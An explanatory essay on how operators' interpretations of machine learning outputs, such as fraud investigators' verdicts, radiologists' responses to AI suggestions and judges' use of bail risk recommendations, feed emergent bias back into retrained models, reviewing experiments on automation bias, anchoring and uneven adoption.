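# How people's readings of machine learning outputs feed new bias back into the model

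## What emergent bias is and how the loop runs

Emergent bias in machine learning is systematic, unfair treatment that arises from a system's use and was not present in its original data or design. It can arise through the people who work with the system. A bank employee, a judge or a nurse reads the software's prediction about someone, interprets it and acts. The action is recorded, and such records are often used to train the software's next version. If people systematically trust some predictions and doubt others, the next version can reproduce that pattern even though no engineer put it there.

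A machine learning model is a mathematical rule that a computer works out from past examples, whereas an ordinary program follows instructions that a programmer wrote. Each example in this training data pairs features, which are facts about a case that are available beforehand, with a label, the recorded answer that the model has to predict, such as "fraud" or "died". *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) gives the usual notation. The true outcome Y is unknown at the moment of decision, so the model computes an estimate from the features X, Ŷ = f(X), and a decision rule turns the estimate into an action. The simplest rule is a threshold, which triggers the action only when the estimate exceeds some value τ. Deployment means using the model on new cases, and retraining means updating a deployed model on data collected since its last version.

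### A fraud model and its investigators

Card fraud detection is a convenient example because the loop is part of the design. The system in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) gives every transaction a risk score and raises a small, fixed number of alerts each day. Investigators examine the flagged transactions, and their verdicts become labels. A "feedback classifier" trains on the recent alerts that investigators have responded to, and a weight sets how much it contributes to the final score relative to a second, "delayed" classifier. Using recent verdicts makes sense because fraudsters change their methods, so a model trained on last year's fraud becomes outdated.

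A bank's fraud model might give a plane ticket bought at night a score of 0.83. The bank's software displays the score as a figure, a red banner or a place in a queue. The choice matters because a banner looks the same whether the score barely passed the threshold or far exceeded it. An investigator decides what the alert means for this customer, then blocks the card, rings the customer or lets the payment through, and afterwards records a verdict of "fraud" or "legitimate". The verdict becomes a label when the model is next retrained, and the retrained model produces the next day's scores.

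An operator is anyone who, like the investigator, reads a model's output and decides or acts on it. In a fully automated system, the decision follows from the prediction alone. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) notes that when a person decides, the decision rule can also include outside information that the model never had. An investigator may know, for example, that the customer rang last week to announce a trip. A person's decision can also be influenced by a hunch about a neighbourhood, or by automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output despite available evidence that it is wrong.

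*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) lists automatic escalations as a source of labels alongside investigators. It warns that when the system automatically blocks a suspect payment, the block masks the label that an escalation would have supplied. Investigators are short of time, and too many alarms tire them. A hurried verdict may therefore be the only evidence the next model gets about a payment.

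Investigators can introduce bias even when a model's error rate is the same for two groups. Suppose a bank has one group of customers with local-sounding names and another with foreign-sounding names, and each group makes 10,000 legitimate payments. The model wrongly flags 100 payments in each group as fraud, so its false positive rate, the share of legitimate payments it flags, is 1% for both. Investigators clear 80 of the 100 wrong flags on local names but only 50 of the 100 on foreign ones. This leaves 20 legitimate payments labeled as fraud in the first group and 50 in the second. A new model trained on these labels may then give higher fraud scores to payments by customers with foreign-sounding names. It could do this even without access to names, by using something correlated with them, such as the country of the shop.

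### From mismatch to feedback

Statisticians use "bias" for any systematic error. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 article *Bias in Computer Systems* reserves the word for systems that systematically and unfairly discriminate against certain individuals or groups in favour of others. Discrimination is unfair, on their account, when it denies someone a good or an opportunity, or assigns them a bad outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. It must be both systematic and unfair to count as bias. A fraud model that consistently overrates the risk of large payments makes a systematic error, but the error is bias only if somebody suffers unfairly from it. A customer who loses a card to a random glitch has grounds for complaint, but the glitch isn't bias because it isn't systematic.

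Friedman and Nissenbaum sorted biases into three categories by origin. Preexisting bias comes from social institutions and practices. If investigators suspected certain districts before the bank bought any software, the training data will include old verdicts that reflect that suspicion. Technical bias comes from technical constraints, including the need to make human judgements fit a computer, as when an investigator has to record "probably" as a yes or a no on a form. Emergent bias appears only once the system is in use. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) still presents the three categories as a founding step in the study of algorithmic bias.

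In 1996, Friedman and Nissenbaum attributed emergent bias to two causes: new knowledge in society that a finished design does not reflect, and a mismatch between the people who use a system and the people its designers imagined. Retraining was not part of their idea. A cash machine with long written instructions would be an example of the mismatch if it were installed where many customers cannot read. The bias would come from the change of surroundings, because the machine itself would be the same.

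In *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making*, Dobbe, Dean and colleagues (2018) reinterpret emergent bias in terms of dynamics. A machine learning system acts on its environment, observes it and may update itself on those observations, so bias can accumulate over time. Their leading example is predictive policing, where arrest records help determine where police patrol, and patrols then produce more arrest records, whatever the true crime rate. They also argue that statistics from a single moment can mislead, because two situations that call for quite different judgements of fairness may have identical statistics at that moment. Only an account of causes over time can then distinguish them.

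This position paper reports no experiment, and its reading of emergent bias leaves things out. The cash machine is a clear case of emergent bias in the older sense, but it has no feedback to study. The scheme also has only two parties, an environment and a decision maker. In the policing example, the decision maker is the whole police department, so the software that draws the map and the officer who reads it count as one. This hides the officer's reading of the map, which anyone interested in how people read outputs needs to see.

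Official definitions have not settled on the newer meaning either. The 2022 glossary from NIST, the US standards agency, defines emergent bias as the use of a system outside its planned domain, and defines "concept drift" in exactly the same words. It has a separate entry for "feedback loop bias", which covers effects that arise when an algorithm learns from users' behaviour and feeds it back into the model. It also lists interpretation bias, where users read outputs through their own views, separately. NIST classes interpretation bias as a human bias and feedback loop bias as a statistical and computational one. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) places misuse of a system under "usage bias" and retraining under a post-deployment stage. These categories are reasonable for an inventory, but they split up the fraud investigators' case, which begins as a human misreading and ends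 as a statistical property of a dataset.

### Where a decision can feed back

In a feedback loop, a model's outputs influence the data later used to update or judge it. Pagan and colleagues classify these loops, and some related ones, by the part of the process that a decision changes. They checked the scheme against 27 papers on feedback in automated decisions, many about fairness, and found five types.

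| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Bias it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes before the model next | People whose accents a voice assistant handles badly stop using it | Representation |
| Individual | The people themselves | Recommended news shifts readers' opinions | Historical |
| Feature | The recorded facts that the model takes as input | Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score | Measurement |
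| ML model | Which cases enter the training or test data | A lender learns about repayment only from people who got loans | Representation |
| Outcome | The outcome, before anyone observes it | A high interest rate makes a "risky" borrower likelier to default | Measurement |

Representation bias occurs when the data don't match the make-up of the population. Historical bias occurs when the data accurately reflect a world shaped by past unfairness. Measurement bias occurs when a feature or label is a less accurate proxy for the real quantity in some groups than in others.

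Each of these loops starts from the final decision, so an operator can start any of them. In the sampling and individual loops, the operator's reading affects the data only through the people subject to the decision, who give up applying or change their minds. The feature loop can be shorter, since a decision may alter a person's record directly. In the ML model loop, an operator who refuses a loan also prevents anyone from learning whether the applicant would have repaid it. In the outcome loop, the operator's decision changes the event that the label will describe.

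The investigator's verdict fits the scheme less neatly. Pagan and colleagues' examples of the ML model loop concern which outcomes are observed, and their outcome loop concerns changes to the outcomes themselves. An investigator who wrongly marks a legitimate payment as fraud changes only its label. This is label contamination, in which labels reflect the model's influence on operators instead of an independent fact. In the scheme, it is closest to measurement bias, because the error lies in how the label records the true outcome. The ML model loop often runs alongside label contamination, because investigators mostly look at what the model flagged.

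Pagan and colleagues used simulations to test whether feedback loops make bias worse. They modelled a platform with 1,000 users in two groups. The platform recommends a single item to anyone whose predicted interest exceeds one half, and it retrains after each round. They ran one example of each type of loop.

The sampling loop created an imbalance where there had been none. Users who received no recommendation left, newcomers resembled the users who had stayed, and the less interested group shrank from 504 members to 89 over 10,000 steps. In the individual loop, recommendations made opinions diverge and widened an existing gap between the groups. In the outcome loop, an initially unbiased model settled at prediction errors of about 0.2, in opposite directions for the two groups. In the feature loop, the platform initially underestimated one group's interest, but the error disappeared as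 accurate new observations came in. In the ML model loop, predictions improved for both groups, but much later for the one that rarely saw the item.

They therefore conclude that feedback can perpetuate, reinforce or even reduce bias. The simulations show that each result is possible, but give little evidence of how common each is. Much depends on the assumptions. For example, the shrinking group shrinks partly because the simulation adds newcomers in proportion to the groups' existing sizes. The people in the model are the audience for the recommendations, and no operator interprets the scores before they become decisions.

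### Three cases at the boundary

People's readings of outputs feed new bias back into a model only when three conditions hold. Unfair treatment must begin or grow while the model is in use, an operator's interpretation of the outputs must contribute to it, and that interpretation must influence the data later used to update or judge the model. Cases that meet only some of these conditions are common and easy to confuse with the full loop.

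Suppose a bank never retrains its fraud model, and its investigators accept the model's flags against foreign customers but double-check the rest. This unfair treatment is emergent bias because it arose in use, from how the investigators read the flags. Without retraining, the bias doesn't feed back into the model, so it stays as large as the investigators make it, and better-trained investigators could end it. If they instead over-trusted every flag equally, they would add no bias of their own and would only pass on any unevenness the model already had.

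A frozen model can still be part of a loop if the bank judges it by the investigators' verdicts. Investigators who trust the model too much agree with it, and the bank mistakes their agreement for accuracy and keeps using the model. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) describes the same practice in medicine, where a company typically scores its diagnostic model by how well it matches doctors' diagnoses, including the wrong ones.

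A model can also be retrained on its own outputs without anyone judging them first. Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) report in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* that this is common in fraud detection. When a bank rejects an account application because a model flagged it, no one learns whether the applicant was a fraudster, and the bank reuses the flag as a "fraud" label. The researchers took more than 500,000 real applications to a large retail bank, about 1% of them fraudulent, and replayed the months in order. In each of four rounds, they trained a new model on labels that included the earlier models' flags and set the threshold so that the false positive rate appeared to be 5%. Measured against the true labels, the false positive rate for older applicants rose from 8% in the first round to 30% in the last.

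The gap between age groups, slight at the start, also widened. Separate thresholds for each group, a standard remedy meant to equalise the rates, did not stop this. The case has both emergent bias and a feedback loop, because unfairness grew in use and the outputs returned as training data. It does not meet the operator condition, because people chose the rule that turns flags into labels but no one read a flag and judged it. A loop can therefore generate unfairness without any human misreading, and an operator could be blamed for a bias that a growing dataset would have produced anyway.

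The third case is the bank from the start of the section, where investigators interpret the model's outputs and their verdicts return to it as labels. Whether this creates bias depends on the verdicts. In a simple formulation by Sühr and colleagues, u is the quality of a model's answers, measured against the truth. A person working with the model delivers answers of quality u + δ, where δ is the person's effect on quality. If the next model learns these answers perfectly, it starts at u + δ. Successive models improve when δ is positive, get worse when it is negative, and stop changing when it reaches zero. The company can't tell whether its models are improving, because it compares them only with the human answers and not with the truth.

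Sühr and colleagues estimated δ in an experiment with 1,408 participants, who each solved ten knapsack problems. The task is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits under a weight limit. Unlike in most such loops, the correct answer can be computed. At many levels of model quality, people improved on the model's suggestion. Sometimes they submitted an answer worse than the suggestion, although comparing the two was fairly easy. Paying them for performance made no difference. Extrapolating from these results, the researchers expect repeated retraining to settle at about 92% of the maximum value. So a loop through operators can improve a model as well as damage it.

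The knapsack problem has no social groups, though. Emergent bias occurs only if δ differs between groups of people for no good reason, as it did when the investigators cleared 80 wrong flags in one group and 50 in the other. Average quality could rise while that difference grew, so a single quality score cannot show unfairness.

### Inherited bias and drift

Much of the best-known evidence of unfair algorithms concerns bias that was present from the start. Baumann describes an American health algorithm that was meant to find patients with great needs and used the cost of their care as a stand-in for need. As a result, it favoured white patients over Black patients. The bias came from the choice of label, so the algorithm could do harm even if nurses read its outputs correctly. A feedback loop can carry this inherited bias forward or enlarge it, and only the enlargement is emergent bias.

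In a working system, pre-existing bias and emergent bias are hard to tell apart from current data alone. Too many fraud verdicts against one group may reflect a prejudice older than the model, a habit investigators formed in responding to its alerts, or both. Separating them requires each group's error rates from before deployment, which an organisation cannot easily reconstruct if it never measured them.

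Drift is a change in the data over time, often unrelated to the model. Pagan and colleagues distinguish outside shocks, such as a pandemic or a financial crisis, from shifts that the deployed model itself causes. A useful test is whether the record would have been different if the model had given another output. When a lockdown moves everyone's shopping online, honest customers start to look like last year's fraudsters regardless of the model's outputs. The wrong flags that follow may fall unfairly on one group. They could even count as emergent bias in the 1996 sense, since the world no longer matches the design, but they aren't feedback because the model didn't cause the change in shopping.

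Fraudsters who study a model and change their tactics are an intermediate case. They respond to the model's outputs, and Pagan and colleagues call such strategic reactions adversarial loops. Pombal and colleagues simulated one by adding two artificial features that made fraud easy to spot in one group, then making those features useless, as if the fraudsters had caught on. The models had relied on the two features and neglected other useful signs, so they became less accurate and less fair. However, the change came from the people being judged and did not involve an operator's reading of the outputs.

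Retraining on fresh data is the usual fix for ordinary drift, and it is why the card-fraud system has a feedback classifier. But when operators' readings of the old model have shaped the fresh data, retraining brings their bias into the new model.

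## How operators come to rely on an output

Operators' readings can enter the next model only if their decisions depend on the current one. If a fraud model is well calibrated, meaning that its scores match real frequencies, about 83 of every 100 payments it scores at 0.83 are fraudulent. But the investigator has to either block the card or not, and the recorded decision no longer shows how often such decisions are wrong. According to *Learning to Trust* (2026), people often accept a prediction when the displayed confidence is high and reject it when it is low. Yet *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) notes that modern neural networks are poorly calibrated and that their high-confidence predictions are often wrong.

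### Wrong suggestions in mammography

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how radiologists respond to wrong outputs. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast images. The researchers supplied a suggested category for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

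When the suggestion was correct, readers at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 19.8% among the 11 inexperienced readers, 24.8% among the 11 moderately experienced readers and 45.5% among the 5 most experienced.

These drops don't measure how much harm the suggestions did, because the radiologists never read the images without suggestions, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. Some of the 12 images may have been hard to read, though difficulty alone can't easily explain so large a gap. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that systems in clinical use make far fewer errors than 12 in 40, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The ten correct suggestions at the start may also have increased the radiologists' reliance on the AI.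 Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, cite earlier work in which people who first saw a correct suggestion relied more on the AI than people who first saw a wrong one.

Experience offered more protection in a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025). Its nine readers looked for aneurysms with and without AI. When scans contained something harmless that the AI marked, inexperienced readers rated them unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way.

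The effect also occurs with human advice. Sánchez describes an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when the researchers attributed it to a human expert as when they attributed it to an AI.

### Cut-offs, anchors and effort

A cut-off hides information from the operator. The commercial software in Taib, Partridge and colleagues' *Automation bias in action* (2026) scored regions of a mammogram from 0 to 100 for suspicion and marked only those that scored 10 or more, so a region that scored 9 looked the same as one that scored 0. Ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided and then read them again with the software six weeks later. On the 14 cancers the software had missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%. On the 14 healthy cases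 with false marks, their specificity (the share they correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%.

One explanation is that readers can inspect and dismiss a mark, but have nothing to inspect when a mark is missing. But everyone read the cases unaided first, so the design can't rule out that readers had become less ready to recall women the second time, which would also produce both changes. The researchers had also put many software errors in the test set, so the software was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases. In AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the full paper, they advise vendors to set thresholds that miss fewer cancers, since readers may dismiss false marks. They also warn against adding marks, because median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more.

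A displayed number can also shift a person's estimate through anchoring, the tendency to give the first piece of information too much weight. Researchers often measure anchoring by the weight of advice, ω, in the formula F = (1 − ω)I + ωA, where I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final answer. Someone who first estimates 20%, sees a prediction of 40% and settles on 30% has an ω of 0.5.

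In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later the experts repeated the task with predictions from a real detection model. In a regression predicting the final answers, the experts' own earlier estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the model's predictions 0.44. A ten-second countdown raised the weight of the model's predictions from 0.41 to 0.48.

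Rosbach and colleagues cite research that treats a weight near one half as a rational use of well-meant, independent advice. But poor predictions still influenced the experts' estimates, although less strongly. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, about 7%, an expert moved from the correct side of a clinically important 25% threshold to the wrong side, in line with an erroneous prediction. In 29 others, an expert moved to the correct side in line with a correct prediction. The countdown didn't make harmful switches more frequent, but their average error was larger with it, at 28 percentage points compared with 19 without it. No group repeated the task without the model, so some switches may be ordinary variation between two readings of a difficult image. On average, the assisted estimates were closer to the truth than the unassisted ones.

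Agreeing with an output is also less work than correcting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in an annotation task. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

Legal risk can encourage operators to accept an output or to reject it. Sánchez notes that a doctor who follows a wrong recommendation may be liable for the misdiagnosis, while a doctor who rejects a correct one may be liable for disregarding available information. Which risk feels greater may depend on what the doctor has to document. If the software requires a written reason only for an override, agreeing is quicker and less conspicuous.

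### When following the model is reasonable

Relying on a wrong output counts as automation bias only if evidence of the error was available. Without such evidence, relying on a model that is usually right is justified, even if the output turns out to be wrong.

Suppose an investigator working alone judges 80 of 100 payments correctly, the model judges 90 correctly, and their errors are unrelated. Both will be right about 72 payments and both wrong about 2. They will disagree about the other 26, and the model will be right about 18 of those. An investigator who knows nothing more about the disputed payments does best by always accepting the model's judgment, even though it will be wrong about 8 of them. But it is automation bias if the investigator follows the model and blocks a card despite a note on the file showing that the customer announced the purchase.

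Experiments often use broader measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, regardless of what the person could have known. By that measure, the sensible investigator over-relies at least 8 times in 100. Rosbach and colleagues recorded people's own answers before they saw the advice, which at least shows when they gave up a correct judgement.

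With a good model, such losses can be rare. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 readings with AI assistance. They corrected an earlier mistake in 477 readings and lost accuracy in 32. Sánchez also reviews MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of breast screening with 105,934 women. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. A hospital that taught its staff to distrust a system like this would give up such benefits.

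### Distrust after errors

People can also rely on a model too little. A 2024 statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, identifies the opposite of automation bias as algorithmic aversion, in which people reject information from an algorithm.

Correcting a model's mistakes can be enough to make people distrust it. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) had people review a simulated system that drew boxes around objects in pictures. Some only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also corrected the boxes. Those who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate. All participants believed it was getting worse, although its accuracy never changed. Another task was partly a matter of opinion, as participants adjusted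 which words best identified a text's topic. There, making corrections didn't lower trust or perceived accuracy, and participants thought the system was improving. Fraud investigators are closer to the people who reviewed pictures, since they spend their days clearing false alarms about payments that either were or weren't fraudulent.

People can also come to distrust the wrong system. Parakh and Feigh had 26 people play a naval strategy game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. Players saw the final result only after several rounds of decisions. After a bad result, they often failed to identify which decisions had caused it, and tended to blame one adviser for failures that its advice did not explain. Operators who learn months later that a decision was wrong face a similar problem.

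How much people rely on a model's output depends partly on their confidence in their own judgment. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of confidence before seeing the AI's recommendation was associated with about 42% lower odds of adopting a recommendation that conflicted with their own view. Such confidence is useful only if it is accurate. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject advice they should have taken. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) also summarises work by Rechkemmer and Yin, who found that a model's observed accuracy affected acceptance more than the confidence it displayed.

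Both tendencies can appear in the same group. The 81 lay participants in Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues' *What's the Difference?* (2026) read descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and then heard a scripted AI recommendation. They changed their answer in 45.7% of trials when the recommendation contradicted it, keeping it in the rest, and in 1.2% when the recommendation agreed. The researchers scored no diagnosis as correct, so the result shows that the recommendations influenced people but not whether this influence improved their diagnoses. Resistance may also vary with the person the decision is about, which is how an uneven adoption rate can become unfair.

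### Explanations and displayed confidence

A common proposal is to show operators why the model gave its output, or how certain it is, so that they can spot errors themselves. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release on the mammography experiment, Dratsch suggested displaying the system's confidence, teaching users how the system reaches its results, and making them feel accountable for their own decisions.

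Some evidence suggests that confidence scores and explanations can help people judge when to rely on an output. Participants in *Learning to Trust* repeatedly predicted whether an AI's answer was correct from its displayed confidence alone. They learned to allow for scores that were too high or too low, and even to read a reversed scale, on which higher confidence meant lower accuracy. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites research in which explanations helped when they revealed where and why the AI might fail. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which sources, and visible inconsistencies in wrong explanations, were associated with less over-reliance, but explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

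*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians more often gave up correct answers when a language model's wrong answer came with a citation they judged supportive. The 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw the model's answer and the texts it cited, rated whether each text supported the answer, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When they had been wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer in 76.9% of cases if they judged at least one citation supportive, and in 34.0% if they judged none supportive. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases without a supportive citation, but in only 8 of 23 with one.

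These 48 decisions are a small sample, and the researchers did not assign the supportive citations at random, so a physician already inclined to accept the answer may have rated its sources generously. Even so, the average gain in accuracy hid the cases where physicians abandoned a correct answer.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 participants judged used-car prices with advice that combined two assessments, one based on photographs and one on technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the two assessments. The researchers chose the cases so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Participants who could see that the assessments agreed followed the advice more often, even though agreement did not make it more likely to be right. Seeing the assessments disagree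 did not change their decisions. Written explanations improved accuracy, mainly because people followed the advice more often. Following it more often helps when 75% of the advice is right, but it does not help people identify which advice is wrong.

The results of a parole experiment were more encouraging. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 lay people to decide parole cases on their own, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The recommendations were right exactly half the time. Participants agreed with 58.9% of them without the chart and 56.6% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The average racial gap in false positive rates, the share of non-reoffenders who were denied parole, was 39.6 percentage points when participants decided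 alone, 19.8 with AI recommendations and 17.0 when the chart was added.

However, each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with AI and 32 with the chart, and gaps that arise by chance shrink with more decisions. Tossing a coin would produce average gaps of about 38, 27 and 20 points. Daish and colleagues report a simulation in which the unequal numbers made no significant difference, but the coin-toss gaps are close enough to the real ones that the claimed gain in fairness remains in doubt.

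Displays of uncertainty are especially weak when the model is confidently wrong. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) reports a very small test in which five medical experts saw uncertainty scores and still agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Explaining the uncertainty helped when the model was wrong and uncertain, but had mixed effects when it was wrong and confident. Lowering the displayed confidence on every output doesn't solve this either. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites work in which hedged wording made people accept fewer answers without improving their accuracy.

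The results are more consistent than they seem. A display helps people tell right outputs from wrong ones if it looks different for each and people can learn what the difference means. Participants in *Learning to Trust* saw a signal that tracked accuracy and had many chances to learn what it meant, while the cue shown to the car-price participants was unrelated to accuracy. A fraud investigator may have a useful score but never find out which cleared payments were fraudulent, which leaves little chance to learn how far to trust the score.

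### What agreement is worth as evidence

Reliance also changes what can be concluded from an operator's agreement with the model. In the earlier example, the investigator and the model disagreed about 26 of 100 payments. The table shows how the record changes as the investigator defers to the model more often, assuming the investigator is as likely to defer when the model is wrong as when it is right.

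| Disputed payments on which the investigator gives way | Verdicts that agree with the model | Model errors among those verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 2 |
| Half | 87 | 6 |
| All | 100 | 10 |

The model is correct on 90 payments in every row, but a bank that scored it against the investigator's verdicts would put its accuracy at 74%, 87% or 100%, depending only on how readily the investigator gave way to the model. Agreement is informative when the investigator judges independently, because the model is then wrong in fewer than 3% of the cases where they agree. If the investigator always gives way, the model is wrong in 10% of those cases, the same rate as before anyone checked, even when giving way is the sensible policy.

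Adding more investigators may not solve the problem. If three of them see the same score before they decide, they may agree only because they all followed it. Their stated confidence is also an unreliable guide. In Röthlingshöfer and colleagues' experiment, people grew more confident when the scripted recommendation agreed with them, although the script did not depend on whether they were right. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents sometimes changed only their confidence after seeing the AI's output, mainly, they said, because they trusted it more than their own first judgement. A bank or hospital that gave extra weight to confident verdicts could therefore favour those the model had influenced most.

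## How operators override outputs unevenly

An adoption rate measures how often operators follow an output when their own judgement would have differed. An average rate can hide that they follow outputs more often for some people than for others. Suppose a model recommends release for 90% of the defendants in each of two groups, while judges deciding alone would release 30% of each, all of whom the model would also release. The model and the judges then disagree about 60% of each group. If the judges follow the model in half of those disagreements for one group but only a quarter for the other, they release 60% of the first group and 45% of the second, a gap that neither the model nor the judges alone would have produced.

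Let H be the share of defendants that judges would release alone, M the share that the model recommends releasing, and a the adoption rate. The share released is D = H + a(M − H). If the model treats two groups alike, M is the same for both, but D can still differ because a does. If judges adopt the same recommendations equally often for both groups, any initial gap between the groups shrinks to 1 − a of its original size, so an adoption rate of one half would halve it. According to Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, this potential to standardise decisions is an important reason courts have started using such tools.

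### Selective adherence in experiments

Operators can adopt outputs at different rates because of selective adherence, which means following outputs that match their expectations about a person or group and discounting those that don't. An operator who expects the worst of a group will accept a model's unfavorable outputs about its members and question the favorable ones. Automation bias, by contrast, would make the operator too ready to accept both.

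Researchers tested for both tendencies in experiments about teachers. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence, and learned that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. The first experiment found no automation bias. The second also varied the teacher's ethnic background, and participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference.

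When the researchers repeated the design with Dutch civil servants, they found no selective adherence. The experiment took place shortly after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, which the researchers suggested had made the civil servants more alert to biased advice. That is plausible, but the experiment could not test it. Officials may also differ from the public in other ways, or the earlier result may have been a fluke.

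An online experiment on criminal risk scores also found racial differences. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, estimated the risk that defendants posed. Seeing a risk score led them to give higher estimates for Black defendants and lower ones for white defendants. Even with the score, they were less accurate than the score alone, so their departures from it made the estimates worse on average. They were also poor at judging how accurate they or the score had been.

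Such participants have less at stake than a judge. In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed 97 papers on AI-assisted decisions by online workers and warn that pay can become the workers' main motive, ahead of the perceived stakes of the decision. Participants on a flat fee earn nothing extra for thinking hard about a defendant, and 41 of the papers mention a basic payment but no bonus.

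### Bail and sentencing

Kentucky's courts provide evidence from real decisions. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, a pretrial officer, who works for the court, describes the case to a judge by phone, and the judge sets bail in a few minutes. Between 2011 and 2013, the officer also calculated a risk score from twelve yes-or-no questions. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the questions. A pending case added seven points, for example, and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added two. The officer told the judge only the risk level, which was low for scores up to 5, moderate for 6 to 13 and high for 14 to 24.

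Kentucky had used risk scores for decades, but in June 2011 a new law added a recommendation that judges not require money for release if the defendant's risk was low or moderate. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how the score was calculated. A judge could override the recommendation by giving an officer a reason, and a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough, according to Albright's 2025 revision of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*.

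Albright compared the change in decisions about low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk defendants, the control group. Decisions without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%. In the 2024 version of the paper, Albright also estimated the effect separately by race, using about 119,000 cases with white defendants and 23,000 with Black defendants.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
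|---|---|---|
| Decisions without money bail before the law | 31.2% | 29.8% |
| Increase after the recommendation | 17.5 points | 9.4 points |
| Approximate share of money-bail decisions reversed | 25% | 13% |

The last row gives a rough estimate of the adoption rate. It divides each increase by the share of defendants who would otherwise have faced money bail, assuming the old rates would have continued. The estimated adoption rate was about twice as high for white defendants as for Black defendants. Before the law, Black and white defendants with the same score received similar treatment. Afterwards, among those with low or moderate scores, white defendants were consistently more likely to avoid money bail.

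Black defendants had higher scores on average, so there would have been a racial gap even if the recommendation alone had decided every case. Albright estimated that gap at 3.3 percentage points, but the actual gap was 9.3 points.

Most of the racial difference came from differences between judges, rather than from individual judges following the recommendation for white defendants and ignoring it for Black ones. When Albright allowed each judge to have a separate response to the law, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, while in a handful the share exceeds 30%. Judges whose caseloads had 10 percentage points more Black defendants responded about 4 points less to the recommendation.

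In a hypothetical court where every defendant gets a lenient recommendation, one judge sees 90 white and 10 Black defendants and follows the recommendation for 60% of each group. Another judge sees 50 of each and follows it for 30% of each. Together they follow it for 49% of the white defendants and 35% of the Black defendants, although neither judge treats the groups differently. This is uneven adoption without selective adherence, and auditing either judge alone would not reveal it.

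*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that a 2019 version of Albright's work attributed the wider gap both to judges in whiter counties complying more and to judges overriding low and moderate risk levels more often for Black defendants. The 2025 version leaves the racial analysis out of its main text.

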